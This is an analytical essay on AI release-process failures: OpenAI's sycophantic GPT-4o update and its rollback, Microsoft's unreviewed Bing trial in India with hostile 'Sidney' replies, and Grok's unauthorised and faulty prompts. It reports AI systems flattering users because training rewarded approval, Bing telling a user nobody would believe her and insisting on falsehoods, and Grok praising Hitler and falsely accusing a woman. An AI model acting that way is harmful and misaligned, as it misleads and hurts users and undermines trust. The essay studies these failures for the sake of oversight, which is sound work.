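| Safety tests | Mostly help given to malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Could block a launch | Among the best candidates |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt in conversation | Evidence | Slightly "off" |
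| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Evidence | Users liked it |

OpenAI also had tests for deception and for hallucination (confident false statements), but used them more to track progress than to stop releases. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Some OpenAI researchers were working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

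OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy earlier. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also blames missing tests, though he goes on to ask what a sycophancy test would have shown.

### How good changes combined badly

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The model's behaviour after training depends on how much weight each signal gets.

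The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately. They included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. Engineers test two changes, each moving a fifth of the total weight from the primary signal to user approval. With either change alone, the honest answer still wins, by 0.66 to 0.58. With both, user approval has two-fifths of the weight and the flattering answer wins, by 0.66 to 0.62. Training then pushes the model towards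 flattery, even though each change passed when tested alone.

OpenAI did test the combined model before launch. However, testing a combination only helps if the tests measure the behaviour that the combination changes.

It is less clear how much each factor contributed. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the cause was too much weight on exchanges users had liked. Training on users' preferences wasn't new. According to Wall Street Journal passages reproduced by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT had been showing users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

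### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI's staff monitored early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. The change was quick because it needed no retraining, and it reduced much of the problem. Engineers began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that all users had the older version by late Tuesday.

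OpenAI therefore took about two days to respond after it recognised the problem, and closer to four after the first complaints. Two days would be slow for conventional software with hundreds of millions of users, but it was fairly quick for a personality change that set off no alarm.

The rollback was also flawed because it restored GG, a version released in late March, even though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. An A/B test usually compares a new version with the current one, so if every update flatters users slightly more than the last, each comparison can look acceptable while the total change becomes large.

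### What a slower rollout could have saved

If OpenAI had given HH to 1% of users and withdrawn it on the same schedule, it would have exposed about 5 million weekly users instead of 500 million, and avoided about 99% of the harm done during the response lag.

That calculation holds only if OpenAI would have noticed the problem just as quickly, which is doubtful. Widespread public complaints and ridicule alerted the company. A 1% canary would have produced roughly 1% of the complaints, from people who didn't know they had a different version from their friends. The A/B test was itself a small release, and it hadn't alerted OpenAI to the problem.

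The update would probably have passed a larger or longer A/B test too. Suppose 53% of users preferred HH's answers. The standard error in measuring that share would be about 1.6 percentage points with a thousand comparisons and 0.05 points with a million. Users did like the update, and the extra data would only have made OpenAI more confident of that.

The test also used much the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings to judge it. Usage was no better as a check, since people may return every day to a chatbot that flatters them. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback can mislead because one flattering answer can be pleasant even if a month of them is tiresome or harmful.

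Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. After a later model came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given sample of conversations. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. If the update had made all 70 worse, the average rating would hardly have changed.

The easiest remedy was to have people or another model read a sample of the A/B test conversations and count the instances of flattery. If one conversation in ten contained an obvious case, someone reading 50 conversations would have a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one. A few days of testing on 1% of users with that measurement would have been more useful than several weeks without it.

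### User approval against expert judgement

Some of the expert testers, who were experienced designers and knew the Model Spec well, told their colleagues that HH felt slightly off in conversation. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold an update with good test results because of a subjective impression, and it chose to launch.

The two accounts differ on how specific the testers' doubts were. OpenAI wrote that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found HH too eager to validate users and had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, testers had identified the sycophancy before the release, and OpenAI's account makes the decision look harder than it was.

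There is still a reasonable case for overruling such doubts. A few specialists who have spent months with the old model may find any change strange. Their taste can differ from the public's, and they can't always explain what would satisfy them. If a feeling were enough to stop a release, the most cautious person on the team could veto any release, and users would wait longer for improvements.

Later events gave this argument some support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, but quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers because so many users objected. Users can value a warm manner for reasons a reviewer might miss. One man, for example, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide.

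But testers' doubts can justify a delay without proving that a model is bad. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. If testers feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it has a serious fault rises from 5% to about 17%. The update is still probably fine, but a one-in-six chance of harming hundreds of millions of people justifies a week's investigation. The case for launching would be much stronger if testers felt uneasy about nearly every update.

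The favourable A/B test should have done little to lower that 17%. Good ratings are reassuring only if a faulty model would have received worse ones, and a sycophantic model would probably receive better ones. The offline tests were little help either, because none of them measured the suspected fault. The testers' doubts and the test results were about different things, so OpenAI couldn't decide between them by comparing how much data each had.

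OpenAI also had options besides launching or cancelling the update. It could have asked the testers for their worst transcripts, turned these into a short test, and run it on both HH and GG. The approvers would then have had a score to consider alongside the A/B results.

Commercial pressure may have made this harder, since a product team has good reason to trust a result that also predicts growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025, and that HH did well on it.

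OpenAI soon called the launch "the wrong call" and said the testers had noticed a problem that its other measurements missed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) agreed, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* he judged that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks.

### Which reforms OpenAI kept

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to change its process in several ways:

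- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and block the launch over problems such as deception or personality even if the A/B test looked good.
- Expert testers would have more influence on the decision.
- Its offline and A/B tests would improve, with new ones for sycophancy and broader ones for compliance with the Model Spec.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers, in an opt-in "alpha" phase.
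- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The sycophancy tests are the clearest success. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports that researchers scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 on the offline test, where lower is better, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, which now measured sycophancy directly, it was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users. When OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer" a week later, it said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy (Ha, 2025, *GPT-5 is supposed to be nicer now*).

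In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who show signs of delusion or mania, which it describes in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a study from the City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also cites work by the nonprofit lab Transluce, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

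It is harder to establish whether bad behaviour now blocks a launch. OpenAI held back a model in 2026, but it released an update that August despite a bad test result. The system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9%. The company launched the update because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during live experiments, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

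This decision was better than the one in April 2025 because the live experiments measured the harm itself instead of users' approval. The simulations were also deliberately difficult, and the new model did better on them than the version from May 2026. But OpenAI had promised to block launches based on proxy measurements even when live results looked good, and here it relied on the live results instead. Dangerous replies about self-harm are rare in ordinary use, so a small live experiment could easily miss a threefold increase. The same system card reports on emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy.

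OpenAI has partly kept its promise to communicate. In its *Model Release Notes* for the April 2025 update, it told users only that "subtle changes" would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Later notices cover changes as small as fewer teasing phrases at the end of an answer, but most list no known limitations. On 10 January 2026 the company reduced the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking, and accidentally also reduced it for users who had chosen the longer setting. It explained both changes in a note dated 4 February.

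The notes also record that OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. Rollbacks should work this way, and this one was possible because OpenAI was already monitoring flagged content.

OpenAI has been less consistent in its use of customer feedback. In April 2025 it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several personalities. Fortune (2026) confirms that users can now choose a style and adjust the chatbot's warmth. But in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals", according to Wall Street Journal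 reporting summarised in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Neither message shows that OpenAI relaxed its tests, and the later models did better on outside tests, but the incentive that favoured HH remained.

### The argument over learning from real use

OpenAI's broader defence is a version of the argument for iterative deployment, the policy of releasing AI systems early and improving them as people use them. The company argued that no set of tests can predict every problem, and that real use helps it find subtle ones, such as changes in tone. It also said it had learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier. OpenAI would have had trouble discovering this change through laboratory tests.

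A study OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supports the general point. Safety researchers had worried that ChatGPT's humanlike voice would make people emotionally dependent, so they surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 recruits for a month. To their surprise, the voice made no difference, and the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average. But the findings came largely from a planned study with recruited participants, which is a safer way to learn than changing everyone's chatbot at once.

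Critics object that users bear the risk while the company learns. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make major life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested an early model around 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back had been foreseen.

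This objection is strong for the April update. Iterative deployment is easiest to defend when a developer has no other way to discover a fault. In this case, the testers had noticed the fault, a competitor had a test for it, and OpenAI had warned against it in its own rules. Real use mainly showed how widely people disliked it.

Problems in real use also come to light only if somebody notices and reports them. HH was so effusive that people mocked it within days. GG was less obviously effusive, and it stayed in service after the rollback. Someone whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged may be delighted with it and see no reason to complain. At that time OpenAI searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three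 of whom died. These cases show how long serious problems can continue when the developer isn't looking for them. They don't show that the chatbot caused each crisis, and HH was live for too short a time to explain most of them.

The promised alpha phase would partly answer the objection, because volunteers would at least know they were testing. No such phase appears in OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026. ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by that month, when OpenAI released an update to paying subscribers on the day it was announced. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) scheduled the new default model for free users for the same week.

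## Bing in 2022 and 2023: a trial that skipped the safety board

In late 2022, Microsoft ran a trial in India that let members of the public use a Bing search chatbot built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The two companies had a joint safety board for such decisions, but Microsoft started the trial without first getting the board's approval. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot internationally, and within days users were complaining that it insulted them and lied to them.

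### A gate shared by two companies

Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019 and builds products on its models, so a new OpenAI model can reach the public through either company. A review inside only one company would miss models released by the other. The joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) covered both. Microsoft (2023) said in a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them to.

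The companies agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release, or before "downstream deployment", which includes putting the model into a product such as Bing. Staff prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them, with results from attack testing and sometimes from outside evaluators. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product, which can include filters and instructions that the bare model lacks.

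Microsoft's account describes a review gate, but it doesn't name the board's members, give the thresholds, or explain what happened when the two companies disagreed. An outsider can't tell who had the power to stop a launch, or whether one company could overrule the other.

The quality of the early reviews is also doubtful, so an approval in 2022 might have been weak evidence that a model was safe. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board of directors until November 2023, and her deposition was played at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), she described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She also said that making AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry, with no clear-cut way to test for safety.

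### The trial in India

In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson seemed to confirm to Futurism that the company had tested the Bing chatbot before its launch. The safety board didn't come up until June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, helped to organise an open letter from AI company employees and told the New York Times about the trial. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, his only specific complaint concerned a belief among some staff that Microsoft had put a newer GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this.

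Microsoft then changed its answer and confirmed to the New York Times that Bing had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board reviewing the test first. This admission is credible because Microsoft had the most reason to deny it.

Other details come from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises its findings about Bing. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the trial, Microsoft went ahead without clearance, and the people using the chatbot didn't know they were trying GPT-4.

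Microsoft's description of the board makes no exception for small trials. Review depended on what the model could do, so a first release to a few thousand people would still have required it. The description dates from October 2023, though, and Microsoft says it kept refining the process, so the rule may have been vaguer a year earlier. Bing's engineers may also have skipped the board because they saw the new model as a routine experiment, since search companies constantly test changes on small shares of their traffic. But if OpenAI did advise against the trial, somebody at Microsoft had reason to know that this experiment was different. xAI and Anthropic later had failures of their own from changes made outside the release process.

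A better argument for the trial is that it was small. A chatbot that is rude to a limited number of users in one country harms few people. A staged rollout exists to find faults at that stage, before more people are exposed to them, but this depends on somebody looking at the results.

### A complaint about "Sidney"

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called "Sidney". Microsoft's code name for the Bing chatbot was Sydney.

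Gupta had told the chatbot that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was better than it was. The chatbot became "very rude", and when Gupta threatened to report it to Microsoft, it replied in part, according to The Decoder, "You cannot report me to anyone" and "No one will listen to you or believe you." Fortune (2023) reports that it also told Gupta "you are irrelevant and doomed". Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta swore at the chatbot.

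The post was dated before the public launch and appeared on Microsoft's own site, so it is unlikely to have been invented later. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but an archived copy survives.

The post doesn't show which model wrote the replies. Microsoft told The Verge in February 2023 that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Gupta may have been talking to one of those models. The timing fits the GPT-4 trial, but no public evidence connects the conversation to GPT-4. Either way, the conversation was a warning about the product Microsoft was about to launch.

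Bing behaved very similarly after the February launch. Users posted screenshots in which it insisted that the year was 2022 and told someone they had "not been a good user" for doubting it, according to an AFP story carried by NDTV. When AFP's reporters asked the chatbot about a news report on its wild claims, it called the report a smear campaign. Prakash (2023) cites a Washington Post exchange in which the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" after learning that the user was a journalist.

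| Behaviour | Gupta's complaint, November 2022 | Reports after the launch, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on a user who disagrees | Called the user foolish or hopeless | Scolded a user for doubting its answers |
| Treating criticism as an attack | Refused feedback and said nobody would believe a report | Called news coverage a smear campaign |
| Arguing for things that aren't true | Argued about an imaginary battle between its creator and Sophia | Insisted that it was still 2022 |
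| Declaring love for a user | Not mentioned | Did so to Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist |
| Helping with wrongdoing | Not mentioned | Gave advice on hacking a Facebook account |

Anyone who had read the November complaint would have known that the chatbot could become hostile when contradicted, and hostility was much of what embarrassed Microsoft in February. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, judged that the November exchange showed all the same misbehaviour. This slightly overstates the similarity, because the complaint contains neither the love declarations nor the hacking advice.

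### Why the warning changed nothing

Seventy-six days before the launch, a real user in the trial gave the kind of warning that trials are meant to produce, and included the chatbot's replies.

Still, one forum post is weak evidence, since support forums are full of angry posts and this user had provoked the chatbot. A reasonable engineer might have dismissed it, but it would have been better to ask how many similar conversations had gone unreported. If one in a hundred users who got such a reply wrote about it, a single complaint would suggest about a hundred hostile conversations. If Microsoft kept the trial's transcripts, someone could have checked by searching them for insults in an afternoon.

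It is not known whether anyone on the Bing team read the post. According to Windows Central's headline, no one noticed, while according to The Decoder's, Microsoft knew the bot was a little weird and launched it anyway. The post supports only The Decoder's claim that Microsoft knew, and only if the right person saw it. But Microsoft told The Verge that what it had learned from the tests in India had informed its work on the new Bing, which makes it harder to believe that the company didn't know.

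Two other accounts suggest that concerns did reach people who could have acted. Kokotajlo told the New York Times he had heard that the safety board learned of the trial from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider release. His account is second-hand, and Microsoft disputed it at the time. According to techyes's summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's team warned Microsoft about the risks of launching too early with an unreleased version of GPT-4. The team said that reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time, but Microsoft went ahead with the launch.

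So poor communication is probably only part of the explanation. Microsoft had a general warning from the company that built the model, and it chose to move quickly anyway. ChatGPT had become very popular in the meantime, which probably made waiting harder.

A review by the safety board might not have prevented this. Before the February launch, by Microsoft's account, its staff and OpenAI's attacked the model extensively, a team of experts then attacked the Bing application in numerous rounds, and other testers used it as ordinary people would. Users still found the hostile behaviour within days. A board relying on the same sort of tests in November might well have approved the trial.

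A review would have been more useful for making Microsoft write down how it would handle the trial's results. The board could have asked who would read the complaints, how many hostile conversations would end the trial, and who had to see the results before Microsoft gave the chatbot to more people. Without answers to those questions, Microsoft had no set process for acting on Gupta's post.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, defended the public preview by telling Roose that problems like these would be impossible to find in a laboratory. He may have been right, but a user in India had already found one of these problems.

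### Limiting the length of conversations

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 to a limited group of users, with a waiting list for everyone else. It told AFP that an early preview could sometimes give unexpected or inaccurate answers, for reasons that included the length of the conversation. Microsoft acted on the problem of length on 17 February, when *The new Bing & Edge* announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day. A turn is one question from the user and one reply from Bing. After five turns, the user had to clear the conversation and start again.

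The cap addressed the cause Microsoft had identified, that very long sessions confused the model. A chatbot writes each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once it has written something sulky, the text it is continuing contains a sulky character, which makes another sulky reply more likely. Clearing the conversation removes that text. Microsoft later called the problem "conversational drift".

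Drift may also help to explain how so much testing could miss the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the first five turns has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a hostile reply, and each turn after the twentieth has a 1-in-1,000 chance. Testers who hold 2,000 conversations of five turns have about a 10% chance of seeing a hostile reply. If they instead hold 200 conversations of 50 turns, they read the same number of replies, but their chance of seeing a hostile one is over 99%. Microsoft hasn't published how long its testers' conversations were, so this is only a possible explanation.

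The cap also let Microsoft contain the failure in a day without retraining the model or withdrawing the product. Most people making a simple search, such as for a restaurant, would hardly notice it. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

People who wanted to talk at length did notice, and Microsoft began relaxing the limits four days later.

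| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |

Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports the first increase, and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reports the later ones. Both give the daily limit in sessions, but Microsoft's notice gave it in turns. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reports that Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice president, acknowledged the rise to 20 and said the company had tested it first.

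Microsoft staged this rollout mainly by conversation length rather than number of users, which was sensible because the risk depended on length. The weak point was the decision before each increase. In its first notice, Microsoft said it would explore raising the caps as feedback came in, but it didn't state what rate of bad conversations would be low enough. The session limit contained the drift, and the daily limit added little because it allowed ten to twelve full-length sessions at every stage.

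Raising a cap also doesn't repair the model. According to techyes, Microsoft worked for months before users could again have long exchanges with Bing without trouble. In its October 2023 statement, Microsoft still listed session-length limits among its safeguards, along with content filters and instructions to the model.

Microsoft imposed the cap ten days after the launch, which is respectable for a fault that no alarm could easily detect, but that was 86 days after Gupta's post.

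### What OpenAI's directors heard

The safety board reviewed models, while OpenAI's board of directors supervised the company, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors could do that only if they knew what the safety board had and hadn't approved, and several people have since said that the directors didn't know.

The first dispute concerns new features for GPT-4. In March 2025 Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal that Altman had told the directors at a meeting in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to the model. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reported that the directors learned about the India trial by accident, when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned the trial.

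Testimony at the Musk trial supports the view that directors knew too little. Toner said she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of notice. Robertson and colleagues note that Zilis is close to Musk and that his lawyers represented her, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

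The second dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath in a video deposition. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), she said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

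Murati is a first-hand witness to what Altman told her. She now runs a competing company, which gives her some reason to be unkind, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman back after the directors dismissed him in November 2023. Her answer about his honesty is only her belief about what he knew, and he could have misunderstood what a lawyer told him.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was needed, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's expert witness, the law professor David Schizer, said a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo's facts were true, so his opinion is not evidence for them. Murati's account doesn't establish that the review was skipped either, because it could have gone ahead even if someone had falsely said it wasn't needed.

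OpenAI's lawyers had already attacked the weakest part of the evidence, a section on this episode in a 52-page memo that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever sent the independent directors in 2023. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Under questioning in October 2025, Sutskever said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati, and that he had not discussed the GPT-4 Turbo matter with Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was at issue. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo therefore adds almost nothing to Murati's testimony, although it may look like a second source.

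Microsoft was also a defendant, and Robertson and colleagues describe its lawyers asking one witness after another to confirm that Microsoft hadn't been there. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it.

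KTVU's *Live updates* reports that in May 2026 the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman said about the safety board or whether it was true. A written approval for each model and feature, available to the directors, would have settled most of both questions in minutes. OpenAI has since moved model approval to other internal bodies.

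## Grok and Claude Code: small changes that escaped release checks

OpenAI and Microsoft designed their safety board to review new models and the products built on them. But a company can change a product substantially without changing its model, and such a change may never reach a board like that. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two public failures of this kind in 2025 with its chatbot Grok. Anthropic had three in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, a tool that lets programmers delegate coding tasks to its Claude models.

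### How a product changes while its model stays the same

The user types only part of the text a language model receives. Before each reply, the product's software combines the user's latest message with the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents it has fetched. It also passes on settings such as reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering. The model's weights determine how likely each reply is for a given input and settings, so a different input changes the likely replies even when the weights stay the same.

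Suppose the furniture retailer adds "answer in under 40 words" to its assistant's system prompt. Before the change, when customers asked about returning a mattress, the assistant gave the 30-day limit and warned them to leave the plastic cover on. Now it has room only for the 30-day limit, so some customers take the cover off and lose their refund. If the retailer tests the model without the system prompt, the score won't change.

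Engineers call the software around a model a harness. Faults in a harness can be hard to notice because the code may run without errors while giving the model the wrong text.

Companies have a launch process for a new model, which takes months of expensive training, but a prompt edit takes only minutes. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that such an edit can quickly alter an AI's behaviour without a full update. Because the edit is in plain English, a reviewer may feel that reading it is enough. A new default setting looks even more harmless, since users could already choose it. CrowdStrike made a similar distinction when it released its code in stages but not its settings.

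The ability to change prompts quickly is valuable. OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by editing its prompt, which helped users before the slower rollback began. That would have been impossible if the edit had needed a two-week review. A company can keep most of this speed by letting the engineer on duty immediately restore any previously approved prompt, while requiring new wording to be tested first.

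### Grok's unauthorised prompt in May 2025

Grok replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got a reply about the genocide claim and an anti-apartheid song. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got a similar reply to a photo from a dog show. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that the answers were so alike that someone had clearly hard-coded them.

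xAI largely confirmed this late on Thursday, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduces. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, and this person had circumvented it. xAI didn't say who it was, how they got around the review or exactly when the company undid the change. Platformer reports that the replies stopped within a few hours, and Newsday that they seemed to be over by Thursday.

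xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The second promise dealt with a weakness xAI already knew about. In February 2025, an employee had told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and President Trump. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said at the time that the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. Three months later, one person could still change the live prompt alone. To prevent that, the software that runs Grok would have to reject any prompt without a recorded approval from a second person, because a written rule can't block a change.

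### The July update

Over the 4 July weekend, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. By 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Grok also harmed at least one identifiable person. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a post in which Grok linked a woman in a video to a named X account and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. The account appears to have nothing to do with her, and what looks like the same video was online four years before the floods.

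Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) includes most of xAI's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that prepares the input for the @grok account. The update unexpectedly added old instructions to that input. xAI's staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the account at about 3:13 pm, roughly 16 hours after the update.

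To find the cause, the staff ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the bad behaviour stopped. They blamed three passages. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. These instructions might produce friendly replies in a thread about gardening, but they encouraged Grok to join in when a thread was full of hate speech. A reviewer who read all three passages could easily approve them, but testing Grok in a hateful thread would probably have exposed the problem.

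xAI deleted the old instructions and reorganised the code. It then replayed the threads that had set off the bad replies, to check that the fault was gone. The company promised more monitoring and new steps before release, but gave no details of either.

Some independent evidence supports blaming the software around the model. On 9 July, thezvi noted in *No, Grok, No* that by all reports only the public account had misbehaved, not the private Grok tab. A fault in the shared model would probably have affected both.

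xAI's explanation may still be incomplete, because the company had also changed Grok's published instructions that weekend. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the new text told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. An X user quoted by thezvi pointed out that a larger edit two days earlier had removed warnings to be careful with posts on X and web search results. thezvi also shows Grok agreeing that Jewish executives put subversive themes into Hollywood films, at a stage before the worst posts. If that began before 11 pm on 7 July, the code update can't have caused all of the antisemitism. The historian Angus Johnston likewise disputed the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, according to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

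### Would the promises of May have prevented July?

The new checks on prompt edits probably wouldn't have prevented the July incident, because they applied to employees modifying the prompt, and the extra instructions came in through a code update. Someone may have reviewed that code without realising what text it would add. To catch this, xAI would have had to compare the model's complete input before and after the update, and stop the release if any instruction had changed unexpectedly.

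Publishing the prompts didn't help either. Willison found that the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed for the posts, never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended updating them automatically with each release. Automatic updates would still have missed text that other code adds later. Publication also let anyone read the weekend's edits, but it didn't let people outside xAI stop them.

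Monitoring should have made the most difference, because the posts were public and easy to recognise. The update went live late in the evening, and if a team was watching all night, it either missed the posts or lacked the authority to act. Even if staff noticed the first bad reply just before noon, they took more than three hours to respond. Monitoring couldn't have prevented the first posts, but someone with the power to switch off the account could have prevented most of the later ones.

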